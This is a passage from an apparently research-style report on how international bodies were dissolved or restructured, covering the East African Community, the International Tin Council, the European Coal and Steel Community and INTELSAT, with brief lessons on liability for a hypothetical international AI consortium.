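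His team of 42 experts spent two years travelling around the region. They counted railway wagons, looked for ships on Lake Victoria, and valued post offices and the harbours at Mombasa and Dar es Salaam, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Jealousies smolder as failed East African Community tries to close books* reported in September 1982. The railways were the most valuable asset, at $576 million.

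Prices were a problem because the three countries had different exchange rates and inflation rates. The eventual solution was to value each corporation as of the date it broke up and convert everything at the 30 June 1977 rate of 8.31542 shillings to the dollar. Fixing the debts in dollars protected Uganda because all three shillings later lost value.

Many of the assets were also gifts from Britain, which made it hard to say which state had paid for them. The pro rata rule divides assets according to contributions, so it can't be applied to a railway that a colonial government built before any of the members existed. Valuing assets at original cost, as the League and the UN had done for the Palais des Nations, would have worked little better for equipment bought over several decades.

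In 1976 World Bank staff showed the governments about five ways to share the debts. Kenya and Tanzania wanted to split the railway debts into equal thirds. The staff preferred to divide them according to where the fixed assets were, which would have cut Uganda's share to 15%. A formula circulating in 1982 gave Kenya 63% of the liabilities, Tanzania 37% and Uganda nothing. Tanzania also wanted compensation for the economic damage it had suffered from the break-up, but Umbricht rejected the claim.

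Umbricht, the mediator, made his final proposals in October 1981. *The mediator East African Community consolidated Report of the Mediator* (Umbricht, 1981) also set out alternative ways of dividing the assets and liabilities. The governments negotiated for another two and a half years.

### The Mediation Agreement

The three presidents signed the agreement in Arusha, Tanzania, on 14 May 1984. The Government of Uganda's *The East African Community Mediation Agreement Bill, 1990* (1990) reproduces the agreement and its annexes. The agreement sets the same shares for assets and long-term debts: 42% for Kenya, 32% for Tanzania and 26% for Uganda. The asset figures in the table are net of short-term debts and exclude the pension funds.

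| US$ million | Kenya | Tanzania | Uganda | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets on its territory | 746.4 (52%) | 504.8 (35%) | 181.4 (13%) | 1,432.6 |
| Agreed share | 601.7 (42%) | 458.4 (32%) | 372.5 (26%) | 1,432.6 |
| Excess or shortfall | +144.7 | +46.4 | −191.1 | 0 |
| Long-term debts | 144.6 | 110.2 | 89.5 | 344.4 |

The stated basis for dividing the assets was their location and the states' "common ownership interests", but no calculation shows how these produced shares of 42 percent for Kenya, 32 percent for Tanzania and 26 percent for Uganda. If common ownership meant equal thirds, a formula combining the two would give each state a share between a third and what it already held. Kenya and Uganda received such shares, but Tanzania received less than both amounts, so the ratio was probably a product of bargaining as much as of any formula.

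World Bank loans made up almost half of the long-term debt. The rest included loans from Canada, Italy, Britain and West Germany, and debts to banks and bondholders. The states divided each loan in the same ratio wherever the money had been spent, so landlocked Uganda took on 26% of the harbour loans. In return, it could claim 26% of the harbours' value.

Each state then made a separate agreement with each creditor and became solely responsible for its own part. This ended the joint guarantees, under which Kenya could have had to pay Uganda's debts. Bondholders living in East Africa had to seek payment from the government of the country where they lived. The state that issued a local currency took responsibility for most other claims in that currency.

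The states kept five institutions in common, including a development bank and a flying school at Soroti in Uganda. In 1987 they reduced the number to three.

### Uganda's balance

Uganda's claim begins with its share of all the net assets, less what it already had:

26% × $1,432.640 million = $372.486 million

$372.486 million − $181.350 million = $191.136 million

Kenya owed Uganda $144.736 million and Tanzania owed it $46.400 million, the amounts by which the assets each held exceeded its share. With this compensation, and after subtracting $89.543 million of long-term debt, Uganda's net position was $282.943 million. Without the compensation, it would have been $91.807 million.

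Tanzania paid its part entirely by cancelling debts. Since the break-up, it had paid $10.2 million more than its share of the Community's loans, while Uganda had paid less than its share, so the two countries deducted that amount first. The remaining $36.2 million reduced what Uganda owed Tanzania under a loan agreement of December 1979, made eight months after Tanzanian troops helped to overthrow Amin. Uganda accepted this as full payment.

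Kenya agreed to pay $144.856 million over eight years, including $120,000 for some equipment, with interest at 7% from the date of signature. It was to pay ten half-yearly instalments of $14.706 million from July 1984, which would have left about $28 million to pay in smaller instalments ending in 1992. The money was to go to the Bank of Uganda's account at the Federal Reserve Bank in New York.

Kenya would have paid less than planned. It could immediately deduct $8.7 million, mostly because it too had overpaid on the Community's loans. That left $136.1 million, from which it could also deduct what Uganda's government and state companies owed to Kenya's government, state companies and private firms. For the first five years, Uganda could take goods, services or property in Kenya instead of cash, after consulting Kenya.

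It is unclear whether Kenya paid every instalment. When the three presidents amended the agreement in February 1987, they changed the list of joint institutions and corrected some entries for airline loans, but they did not change Kenya's payment schedule. This is weak evidence that payments had not broken down by then.

### What possession decided

Almost all of the property went to whichever state already held it. No state had to give up a harbour, a railway line or a telephone exchange. These are hard to move, as a data centre would be, and the states had been running them for seven years.

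The main exception was railway coaches and wagons, which can cross a border. Railway officials met in Kampala in December 1982 under a British engineer and listed every vehicle in Kenya and Uganda. They left out those that had reached the end of their working lives. If a railway had wrecked a usable vehicle in an accident, the loss counted against that railway. The officials divided the remaining 6,863 vehicles by type, age and technical features, and agreed on how to mark each one. Uganda's share was 107 coaches (21% of the total) and 932 wagons (15%), and Kenya had to transfer any of these that Uganda did not already have.

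Otherwise, the agreement mostly gave legal title to the states that already had the property. Under the Government of Tanzania's *East African Community Mediation Agreement Act* (1987), the assets allocated to Tanzania became its government's property, ten years after it had taken them over. Uganda's 1990 bill left in place any transfers that the government had already made to its own public bodies. The Government of Uganda's *The East African Community Mediation Agreement Bill, 2024* (2024) was another attempt to give the agreement the force of law, forty years after the signing.

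The mediation did change how much each state had to pay for what it kept. Uganda held only 13% of the assets, but it came away with a claim to 26%. It could not have proved this shortfall without Umbricht's inventory, which showed what was in Kenya.

The delay reduced the value of Uganda's compensation, because Kenya and Tanzania had the use of the property between 1977 and 1984 but paid no interest for those years. At 7% a year, $191 million would have grown to about $304 million by the signing in 1984. Discounted at the same rate, the compensation was worth about $120 million in 1977, which would have brought Uganda's share of the assets to roughly 21%.

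Kenya may have agreed to pay because it needed loans and export sales that it could not get by keeping the property. In 1976 Kenya and Tanzania had asked for separate guarantees on the Community's loans, and World Bank staff had discussed suspending all lending to the three countries if the debts went unpaid. Kenya had also made about three-quarters of the sales between the three countries in 1974, according to Mwase's figures, and the closed border cut it off from the Tanzanian market. A state without such creditors or lost trade would have had much less reason to compensate a neighbour for property it already controlled.

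### The staff pensions

Former employees held none of the property and took no part in the negotiations. In March 1984, the Crown Agents, a British body that managed money for colonial and Commonwealth governments, held £20.6 million of the Community's pension fund in London. The states put this money under a board of their three central bank governors until actuaries could work out how to divide it.

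Each government became responsible for paying pensions to its own nationals and to staff whose last post had been on its territory. On a literal reading, a Ugandan who had retired from a job in Nairobi could claim from both Uganda and Kenya, and no rule settled which should pay. Only the states could take a dispute to the agreement's arbitration tribunal, so pensioners had to find another court.

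In Tanzania, payments began on 29 November 1999, according to court documents cited in The Standard's *44 years and still counting*. The Court of Appeal of Tanzania's *Civil Appeal No. 73 of 2014* (2016) recounts that former employees sued in 2003 and reached a settlement with the government in 2005, under which 31,831 people were listed for payment. The finance minister later told parliament that the government had paid 31,519 of them by 2010 and another 269 by 2013. Nation's *Tanzania pays out Sh5.8bn to 30,000 former EAC workers* gives the total as $58.4 million, or about $1,800 per person. Some former employees rejected the settlement and took Tanzania to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. In a later case there, 1,747 former employees claimed unpaid benefits.

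In 2010, 749 former employees sued Kenya in the East African Court of Justice, the court of the new East African Community that the three states had founded in 1999. They argued that Kenya had violated the new Community's treaty by not paying them. The court dismissed the case because the treaty did not apply retrospectively (East African Court of Justice, *Emmanuel Mwakisha Mjawasi & 748 Others Versus The Attorney General*, 2011). The claimants lost again on appeal (East African Court of Justice, *Former EAC Employees Lose Latest Bid For Terminal Benefits*, 2012). Neither ruling settled whether Kenya owed them the money.

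A new treaty among the same states therefore did nothing for people with claims against the old organization. The 1984 agreement helped them more because it named a government that had to pay, but it set no deadline. In a case that reached Uganda's Court of Appeal in 2022, lawyers were still arguing over what the agreement meant for former railway workers, according to the judgment published by ULII, a Ugandan legal database. Tanzania was still paying 1,794 former employees in 2025. The Daily News' *Ex-EAC staff paid 1.0bn/- long awaited pension payments* reports that payments for April to June totaled 1.085 billion Tanzanian shillings, or about 200,000 shillings a month for each pensioner.

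## The debts of the International Tin Council, 1985–1990

Unlike the World Bank in East Africa, the banks and metal brokers that dealt with the International Tin Council had no guarantee from its members. When the Council stopped paying on 24 October 1985, it owed them almost £900 million, and its member states denied that they were legally liable for any of it.

### How the Council ran out of money

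The Council's job was to keep the price of tin steady. Under a series of treaties that began in 1956, tin-producing and tin-consuming states agreed on floor and ceiling prices. The Council could limit its producing members' exports. It also ran a buffer stock, a reserve of tin and cash, whose manager bought tin when the price fell to the floor and sold it when the price reached the ceiling.

The sixth and last treaty took effect in 1982. The House of Lords (1989), then Britain's highest court, counted 23 states and the European Economic Community as members. The United States and Bolivia had left, and Brazil had never joined. The treaty provided for a stock of 50,000 tonnes of tin. Governments were to pay for 30,000 and the Council was to borrow the money for the rest, using tin as security. Governments paid for only 20,000.

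Under the second treaty, the first to allow the Council to borrow, consuming countries would owe nothing on loans secured by tin. The 1982 treaty's article on borrowing omitted this exemption but did not require members to pay either. On closure, the manager was to set aside enough to repay the loans, selling tin if necessary, and to refund members' shares. If the Council could not meet its obligations to its staff, members would contribute more. The treaty had no rule for a buffer stock worth less than its debts.

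According to Mallory's *Conduct Unbecoming* (1990), the International Tin Council's members cut their exports by almost 40%, but Brazil and smugglers sold more, and by 1984 members controlled only 52% of world production. The Council kept buying tin, including 51,665 tonnes in 1982. It had set its price band in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar, but it borrowed and traded in sterling. As the dollar rose, the floor price in sterling went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985.

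The Council made its money go further with forward contracts, agreements to buy tin at a later date. These took tin off the market but cost little at the time. In the spring of 1985 the pound recovered and the sterling price of tin fell, which reduced the value of the tin the banks held as security. Canada wanted to lower the floor price, but Malaysia had enough votes to block this on its own. In October the banks froze the Council's credit.

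The auditors put the Council's gross liabilities at £897 million. It owed a third of this to sixteen banks and other financial institutions, and the rest to brokers on the London Metal Exchange. It held or controlled about 79,000 tonnes of tin and had agreed to buy another 63,504. On those forward purchases alone, each £1,000 fall in the price per tonne would cost it about £64 million. The price soon dropped by a third, to about £6,000, and by March 1986 it was below £4,000.

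The price fell partly because traders expected the creditors to sell all this tin at once. To avoid that, the creditors proposed a new company, "Newco", which would take over the Council's assets and debts and sell the tin over three years. They asked governments for £200 million and offered £70 million themselves. Most members gave conditional support, but Indonesia and Thailand refused in March 1986. Indonesia's share would have been £15 million. Britain's trade minister told Parliament that his government had been ready to accept its share of the liabilities (Hansard, 1986).

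### Four routes through the English courts

The creditors first pursued the Council itself. A 1972 British order gave it immunity from lawsuits, but the Council could waive that immunity, and creditors could enforce arbitration awards. Standard Chartered Bank had a loan letter in which the Council accepted the English courts' jurisdiction. Several brokers won awards, one for about £16 million.

This route worked in law, but the money soon ran out. In April 1986 the Council settled with three creditors, mostly in tin. Standard Chartered received 874 tonnes and £1.2 million. Creditors who acted later found no free assets left. A court later ordered the Council to disclose its assets. It had a little over £100,000 in its administrative account, and members, mainly Nigeria and Zaire, owed it £5.7 million. The creditors took the money in the account in July 1988, and the Council had to dismiss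 its staff.

In an ordinary insolvency, a liquidator would have prevented this race for the assets by sharing them among all the creditors. One broker, Amalgamated Metal Trading, therefore asked the High Court in November 1986 to wind up the Council as an unregistered company. The creditors also hoped that a liquidator would act in the Council's name to claim contributions from its members. The judge struck out the petition because company law did not extend to an organization that states had created by treaty. The Court of Appeal agreed, and the creditors did not take this claim further. Lord Oliver later explained in the House of Lords that Parliament might have wanted this result because states would be reluctant to let the courts of one member wind up an organization that belonged to all of them.

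Another broker, Maclaine Watson, asked the courts to appoint a receiver to collect what the Council was owed. The firm argued that the Council had traded at its members' request and so had a right to recover its losses from them, which a receiver could enforce even if the Council would not. The courts ruled that any such right had to come from the tin treaty. Parliament had never made the treaty part of English law, so English judges could not decide what it required members to pay.

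That left direct claims against the member states. The creditors had four arguments, and the House of Lords rejected them all on 26 October 1989:

- The Council was only a name under which the states traded together. The judges answered that the 1972 order had given it "the legal capacities of a body corporate". It was therefore a separate legal person, and its contracts were its own.
- Even as a separate person, it could be like a Scottish partnership, whose partners must pay the firm's debts. The judges agreed that Parliament could create such a body, but found nothing in the order to suggest that it had.
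- International law makes members liable unless the treaty excludes it. The judges found no such rule, and said they could not have enforced it against the states anyway.
- The Council had acted as the members' agent. Lord Oliver answered that only the treaty could show this, and that under the brokers' standard contract the Council was dealing on its own account.

The Council's separate legal personality largely determined who was liable for its debts. Once the judges accepted that the Council was a legal person, they could apply the ordinary rule of English contract law that only the parties to a contract are liable under it.

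Lord Templeman added the practical objection that, if the creditors had won, they would all have collected from the United Kingdom, the one member they could easily make pay in an English court. Britain would then have had to ask the other members for their shares, and no English court could have made them contribute. The states might also have disagreed about the shares, since some might have offered equal parts and others only the percentage they had contributed to the buffer stock.

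Lord Oliver's reasoning went further than the case required. He thought that even if the treaty had explicitly said members would underwrite all the Council's liabilities, the creditors would still have lost in an English court unless Parliament had put that promise into a statute.

None of the judges defended the governments' conduct. Lord Griffiths dismissed the appeals "with regret" and said that the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He thought that the fair solution was for the governments to pay in proportion to their contributions to the buffer stock, but that they would have to arrange this through diplomacy.

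### The settlement

By 1989 the creditors were claiming £513 million and the members were offering £150 million. Britain and Japan closed the remaining gap in December by offering more than their proportionate shares. All known creditors supported the agreed sum of £182.5 million, payable on 30 March 1990, according to Hansard (1990).

That is about 36% of the £513 million. Mallory puts it at about 40%, while The Northern Miner's *Metal snips Bougainville on care and maintenance* reported that 36 creditors had accepted slightly more than a third. Britain contributed at most £31.79 million, or 17% of the total. Mallory reports that Japan offered £40 million, or 22%. If Japan paid that much, the other members contributed about £111 million, but he gives no breakdown.

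No member admitted liability, but governments paid almost as much as the £200 million the creditors had asked them to put into Newco four years earlier. Newco would at least have owned the tin and might have returned some of the governments' money.

The tin treaty had expired in June 1989. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes terminating the Headquarters Agreement* (1990) dates the Council's dissolution to 31 July 1990, four months after the payment was due. Delaying the dissolution was sensible because it let the members use the Council to approve the settlement without accepting the debts as their own.

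### Do members stand behind the debts?

After English judges had decided what English courts could do, lawyers still disagreed about what international law required of the members. Lord Justice Nourse, who dissented in the Court of Appeal in 1988, would have made the member states pay. In his view, an organization's separate legal personality did not by itself remove its members' liability, so a treaty that said nothing about debts left the members responsible for them.

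There is a good practical case for holding members liable for an international organization's debts. Members control the organization and benefit from its work, and no national insolvency law protects the people who deal with it. The creditors also pointed to sixteen treaties that expressly exclude members' liability, an exclusion that would be unnecessary if members were never liable. But many other treaties have no clause on the subject, and the judges could not draw a conclusion from the pattern.

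On the other view, a state owes only what it has agreed to pay. Governments would be less willing to join organizations if membership exposed them to unlimited debts. Lord Oliver also noted that the writers who favoured liability had not settled whether creditors had to claim from the organization first, or whether each state owed the whole debt or only a share.

The evidence is mixed on whether people at the time expected member states to pay the Council's debts. In May 1985 the Council's chairman told members that they would have to pay any debt left after a collapse. But a Bank of England official had warned the Metal Exchange in February 1984 not to assume that any government would provide more money. Mallory points out that the banks had demanded tin worth 125% of their loans as collateral, and that they asked for government guarantees as soon as the Council failed. Lenders who believed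 that rich states already backed the debt would have had less reason to do either.

In 1995 the Institute of International Law, a private association of leading international lawyers, sided with the states, finding "no general rule of international law" that made them liable solely because they were members (quoted in Reinisch, 2023, *First report on the settlement of international disputes*). The Institute wanted organizations to address members' liability in their own rules. Where those rules make members liable, it recommended binding arbitration over how much each must pay and whether members must provide the organization with funds. The Tin Council's creditors had no such procedure when they asked for a receiver.

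The International Law Commission reached a similar position in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations. Under Article 62, a member is responsible for an organization's wrongful act if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party or has led that party to rely on it. This responsibility is presumed to be subsidiary, so the organization remains the main debtor. The articles are not a treaty, and they do not directly cover an unpaid bank loan because they deal with breaches of international law.

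The reliance test would probably not have helped the tin brokers, because British officials told the Metal Exchange in June 1985 that there was little hope of a government guarantee. The officials did not tell the banks, so the banks would have had a slightly better argument, although failing to warn a lender is different from encouraging it to lend.

The Commission returned to international organizations in 2022, when it began work on settling their disputes and appointed August Reinisch to lead it. In a questionnaire, he asked states and organizations how they resolve contract and other private-law claims, and whether they waive immunity when no other procedure is available. This work could make it easier for claimants to get a ruling, but the tin brokers already had rulings against a Council that didn't have the money to pay them.

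### When the losses fall on strangers

Lord Templeman had little sympathy for the creditors because traders know to ask for guarantees or security before dealing with a corporation. People harmed in an accident have no chance to do so. If an AI consortium's system disabled hospital computers in several countries and the members responded by closing the consortium, the patients and hospitals would be creditors who had never chosen to deal with it.

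The rules that applied to the Tin Council would have done little for such people. Its agreement with Britain provided for arbitration of non-contractual claims, but an award would have been worth no more than the awards the brokers held. Mallory reports that the creditors also sued the members for negligence and fraud and lost, partly because the judge found that members owed them no duty of care. A consortium's assets might also be harder to use to pay debts than tin. If its members considered its AI models too dangerous to sell, the consortium could be unable to pay its creditors even if the models were very valuable.

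States have accepted liability to third parties before, in the 1972 convention on damage from space objects. A claim against an international organization goes first to the organization. If it has not paid the sum due within six months, the claimant state can turn to the organization's members that are parties to the convention, which are jointly and severally liable. This protects victims well, but the richest member could have to pay the whole bill. Fixed shares would be easier for states to accept, but victims would not be fully compensated whenever a state refused to pay.

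Whichever they chose, the founders of an AI consortium would need to make the promise enforceable by claimants. In a country like Britain, where claimants cannot enforce a treaty in court unless legislation gives it effect, that means a statute as well as a clause in the founding treaty. A compensation fund that members pay into in advance, or insurance, would be safer still, because victims would not depend on the goodwill of governments that had just abandoned the project.

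The World Bank's closure clause puts creditors ahead of members, but some victims of an AI accident might not discover the damage until after the consortium had closed. The liquidators would have to hold back part of the assets for several years and keep someone in office to receive claims, as the League of Nations did on a small scale for its last lawsuit. Nobody could know how large this reserve should be, and members would be tempted to underestimate it once the consortium had failed, so they would do better to agree on a minimum when they founded it.

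## The European Coal and Steel Community and its planned expiry in 2002

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty founding the European Coal and Steel Community in Paris in April 1951 to create a common market in coal and steel. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952 for a term of fifty years, so members knew from the start when the Community would close. When the treaty expired on 23 July 2002, the Community had enough money to repay all its lenders.

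By then the Coal and Steel Community had the same fifteen members as the European Community, the broader organization that the European Union replaced in 2009. The two had shared a Council of member states' ministers and an executive Commission since 1967. The European Community was the obvious body to take over the older organization's functions, but the states still had to decide who would own its money.

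### Whose money it was

The Coal and Steel Community charged firms a levy on the coal and steel they produced. It also borrowed money from investors and lent it out. Over its lifetime it lent about €24.5 billion, €23.8 billion of it borrowed, according to the final report by the EU's Court of Auditors, which the European Parliament's *2002 discharge* (2003) summarizes.

The firms had a good moral claim to whatever was left, since most of it came from their levies. But refunding them would have meant tracing half a century of payments, some from companies that no longer existed. The member states had the legal claim. In early 2002 their governments stated that ownership of the funds would "revert to the Member States" on expiry, which fits the pro rata rule. But that rule depends on what each member paid in, and the levy had come from firms, so the governments would have had to agree on some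 other basis, such as each country's coal and steel production. The European Community's claim was practical, because it would be responsible for both industries from 24 July 2002.

Discussion of the expiry began in the early 1990s. The European Communities' *ECSC financial report 2001* (2002) lists renewing the treaty and ending it early among the options. By June 1997 the heads of government, meeting in Amsterdam, had backed using the money for research. The European Commission's *Draft decision of the representatives of the Governments of the Member States* (2000) explains that the assets came mainly from the levy, so they should benefit the coal and steel industries, and that research was the most suitable way to do this. The money would benefit the industries as a whole and would not be refunded to individual firms.

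### Debts first, then research

The states put this into a protocol attached to the Treaty of Nice, which they signed on 26 February 2001. The *Protocol on the financial consequences of the expiry of the ECSC Treaty* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2001) provided that all ECSC assets and liabilities would pass to the European Community on 24 July 2002. The Community would keep the net worth separate from its other money, under the name "ECSC in liquidation". The income would form a Research Fund for Coal and Steel, which could pay only for research related to those two industries. The Council had to adopt the detailed rules unanimously, so each government kept a veto over the use of money that might otherwise have gone partly to its own treasury.

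Protecting lenders took priority over funding research. While the Coal and Steel Community existed, it could raise its levy if a steel company failed to repay a loan. Nobody would have that power after the expiry, which is probably why the Commission decided in September 1996, six years before the closure, to hold reserves equal to all outstanding loans that no member state had guaranteed. The reserves were complete on the day the Community closed.

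The Coal and Steel Community still had these obligations when it expired:

| Obligation on 23 July 2002 | € million | Expected to end by |
|---|---|---|
| Interest subsidies | 16.8 | 2004 |
| Aid for redeploying workers | 132.6 | 2006 |
| Social measures | 70.6 | 2007 |
| Research grants already promised | 180.8 | 2008 |
| Borrowings | 742.5 | 2019 |

The ECSC held €1,676.6 million in liquid assets and was owed €768.8 million on loans it had made. Together, these came to more than twice what it owed.

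The liquidation rules required the Commission to set aside enough to pay investors in full and on time, so that the debt could keep its top credit rating. The Commission then had to cover the grants and aid promised before the expiry, and it could invest only the remainder for the research fund. If a borrower defaulted, the loss would reduce the capital first and that year's income only afterwards, so one bad loan would not suddenly stop research grants. Defaults turned out to be a small problem. *The European Coal and Steel Community* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) reports losses of €22.2 million from winding up the loans between 2012 and 2018, after the forced restructuring of one of them.

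Estimates of the sum transferred range from €420 million to about €1.6 billion. The Commission had expected to administer the higher amount, which is close to the combined total of the €1,188.9 million in own funds shown in the closing accounts and the €400.9 million already promised in grants, aid and subsidies. The 2019 review puts the equity in July 2002 at only €420 million. This is less than the own funds by almost exactly the amount of the loans then outstanding, so it may exclude reserves held against those loans. The most useful figure for what was left after debts is about €1.2 billion, which is also roughly what the auditors expected to remain after the liquidation.

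### The protocol that came too late

The protocol could not take effect until every member state had ratified the Treaty of Nice. In May 2001 industry ministers settled the remaining details of the research fund but could not formally adopt them before ratification, according to *Industry ministers approve successor to ECSC* from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. About three weeks later, Irish voters rejected the treaty in a referendum, for reasons unrelated to coal and steel. The protocol was now unlikely to be in force by July 2002.

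Without the Treaty of Nice, the money would have passed to fifteen governments on 24 July, and nobody would have had clear authority to collect loans or pay investors. On 27 February 2002, the governments therefore agreed on a stopgap, the *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Member States* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2002). It was an agreement among themselves, outside the European Community's normal lawmaking, so it did not depend on the treaty. As the future owners of the money, they could tell the Commission to manage it for them.

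The stopgap used the same rules on debts, investments and research that the Commission had proposed for the permanent arrangement, and it was to lapse once the European Community became the owner of the funds. The governments also recorded that a fall in the value of the funds could not create any additional liability for them. The Tin Council's members had argued for years about whether they had such a liability.

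Even the stopgap was not certain to take effect in time, because it would bind Austria and Spain only once they had notified the Council that they had completed their national procedures.

Irish voters approved the Treaty of Nice at a second referendum in October 2002, and it took effect on 1 February 2003. The Council adopted three decisions to implement the protocol that day, according to Agence Europe's *Council adopts three decisions addressing post-ECSC* (2003). The European Community became the owner of the money, retroactively from 24 July 2002. For just over six months, the Commission had managed the money for the member states under rules meant for the Community as owner. This worked because the manager and the rules stayed the same when the owner changed.

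### Treaties with outside states

The Coal and Steel Community also had agreements with non-member countries, none of which provided for the Community's expiry. The Commission proposed a solution on 20 June 2002, and the Council adopted it on 19 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 23 July, the treaty's last day, according to the dates in EU Monitor's *Consequences of the expiry of the ECSC (ECSC) Treaty* (2002).

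The transfer took two decisions. The governments, acting as members of the Coal and Steel Community, decided that the European Community would take over the Coal and Steel Community's rights and obligations under the agreements. The Council of the European Union accepted them for the European Community in its *Council Decision of 19 July 2002 on the consequences of the expiry* (2002). The Council also told the Commission to inform the countries concerned, make technical changes and negotiate amendments where appropriate.

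The Council did not make the succession conditional on the consent of the outside states that had agreements with the Coal and Steel Community. Its decision could commit the European Community to those agreements but could not oblige an outside state to accept a new partner. Outside states had little reason to object, since they would be dealing with the same fifteen member states and the same Commission. An organization whose successor had different members could not rely on its partners to accept the change, and they might use it to ask for better terms.

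### What the fixed date made easier

The Commission used the long notice mainly to wind down the finances. It cut the levy to zero from 1998 because the organization already had enough money to last until 2002. It built up the reserves against unpaid loans and could close the accounts on an undisputed date. The East African mediator, by contrast, had started without an agreed closing date or a list of the assets.

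The fixed date only partly explains the difference. The Coal and Steel Community held €1,129.4 million of its own funds in bonds and similar securities, which have a market price. Its member states were also on good terms and belonged to the organization that received the property. Fifty years' notice would probably have helped Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda much less, because they would still have had to decide who should get the railway workshops in Nairobi.

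The governments made poor use of their notice when they arranged the legal transfer. They had agreed on the purpose of the money by 1997, but they signed the protocol only seventeen months before the expiry and made it depend on the Treaty of Nice, which was much larger and more controversial. They had a better opportunity at the Amsterdam summit of June 1997, where they also agreed on the Treaty of Amsterdam. That treaty took effect in May 1999, so a protocol attached to it would have been in force three years before the expiry. The European Parliament's *2000 discharge* records that the Court of Auditors, in its report on the year 2000, found that the Nice protocol was still the only decision the states had taken on the liquidation.

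The Coal and Steel Community also kept making commitments that would outlast it. It made its last housing loans to staff in June 2002, a month before it expired, and some of these run until 2027. Staff owed only €0.8 million at the end of 2018, but a liquidation cannot finish while there are loans to collect. A rule against new long-term loans in the Community's last few years would have avoided this with few drawbacks.

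Nobody planned for the rights to inventions as carefully as for the money. The Coal and Steel Community's research contracts entitled it to a share of the proceeds from any resulting patents. In its *2002 discharge* (2004), the European Parliament noted that the Community had paid about €800 million for steel research over fifteen years and had generally not collected that share. Parliament asked the Commission to register the patents and enforce the claims. By then the Community had been gone for almost two years, and some of the evidence was presumably harder to find than when the grants were new.

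### The research fund since 2002

Shortly before the expiry, Agence Europe's *Commission ready for post-ECSC* (2002) reported that officials expected the ECSC's money to earn about €60 million a year, with more than €43 million going to steel research. The fixed split of 72.8% for steel and 27.2% for coal still applies.

To protect researchers from sudden swings in investment income, the Commission moved the yearly research budget only halfway towards the latest result:

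new budget = previous budget + ½ × (latest income − previous budget)

A reserve covered the difference when income fell and grew when income rose. The fund had €22 million for 2019, but its investments earned only €3 million in 2018. The formula set the 2020 allocation at about €12.5 million, so the reserve had to supply about €9.5 million. The reserve softened the fall but could not replace lost income for long. It had shrunk from €55 million at the end of 2008 to €13.4 million at the end of 2018, mainly because interest rates had collapsed. The Commission considered €40 million a year the minimum for a successful programme.

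The capital itself looked healthy, having grown to €1.5 billion by the end of 2018. Part of the increase came from an accounting change, and €212 million came from countries that joined the EU in 2004, 2007 and 2013. Parliament reported that those joining in 2004 paid according to the size of their mineral resources. When Britain left, the withdrawal agreement entitled it to its share of the net assets in five yearly instalments from June 2021. Under a clause like CERN's, it would have received nothing. The states therefore continued to treat the money as partly theirs, even though it legally belonged to the EU.

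In 2021 the Council allowed the Commission to sell part of the capital to provide €111 million a year. Of this, €40 million was for general coal and steel research and €71 million for near-zero-carbon steelmaking and the reuse of closed coal mines, according to EU Monitor. After investment losses in 2022 and 2023, asset sales paid for all the new research grants offered in 2024 and 2025.

In its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the adoption of the Research Programme* (2025), the European Commission then proposed spending all the remaining money over four years, at €200 million a year. The Council of the European Union chose a slower pace. Its *Council Decision laying down the measures necessary for the implementation of Protocol* (2026) provides for up to €120 million a year from 2027 to 2033 and commits whatever remains in 2034. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according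 to era.gv.at's *Council approves reform of Coal and Steel Research Fund* (2026), which puts the total at about €800 million.

The states set up the fund to spend only its income, but they are now spending the capital too. They did not have to amend the protocol, which reserves the income for coal and steel research and describes the capital as "intended for research" but does not expressly forbid selling it. The Council argued that income alone could no longer pay for a programme large enough to be useful, and that it could sell the assets safely because the old debts were almost gone. It expects that the liquidation can be completed from August 2027, twenty-five years after the treaty expired. The restriction to coal and steel has lasted, but preserving the capital would have required an explicit rule in the protocol.

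## Intelsat: from treaty organization to private company

INTELSAT, the treaty organization that ran the first global network of communications satellites, handed its property to a private company, whereas the Coal and Steel Community's money had passed to another public body with the same members. In July 2001 the new company, Intelsat, took over the satellites, and the organization's investors received shares in the company. The members kept the treaty organization in existence, under the new abbreviation ITSO, to check that the company continued to serve countries that might be unprofitable.

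### Who owned the satellites

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to build a single global satellite system. Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes early INTELSAT as the model. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system. A permanent treaty took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% regardless of use, and COMSAT later lost its role as manager.

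Governments signed the treaty, but they did not have to invest. Each government could choose a telecommunications operator to sign a separate operating agreement and provide the capital. The American investor was COMSAT, and in many other countries the investor was the national telephone company. The investors, rather than the governments, therefore had the financial claim on INTELSAT.

Until 1973 the investors owned the satellites jointly, each holding a share of every satellite. The permanent treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), made the organization itself the owner. Under INTELSAT's operating agreement, the organization also took on most of the debts. INTELSAT had to buy out any investor whose state did not join the new treaty. If they still disagreed about the price after a year, INTELSAT had to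 set aside the sum it had offered and the investor could ask for arbitration, so the dispute could not delay the transfer.

### Buying in and cashing out

Each investor's share was its percentage of all satellite use, measured by the charges it owed over the previous six months. INTELSAT recalculated the shares every March and whenever an investor joined or left. The minimum share was 0.05%, even for a country that did not use the system. An investor whose use had grown could ask to keep its old share if other investors were willing to take up the difference.

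When shares changed, the investors settled up in two steps:

value of INTELSAT = original cost of its assets − depreciation − debts

payment = value × (new share − old share)

INTELSAT also corrected the value for any return on capital it had underpaid or overpaid. If its assets had cost $1,500 million, with $600 million of depreciation and $100 million of debts, INTELSAT would be worth $800 million. An investor whose share rose from 2% to 3% would pay $8 million, which would go to investors whose shares had fallen. If that investor then left, INTELSAT would owe it $24 million, less anything the investor owed INTELSAT. Payment could take several years, with interest. These rules applied to the Republic of China (Taiwan), which withdrew in December 1976, eight months before the People's Republic of China joined.

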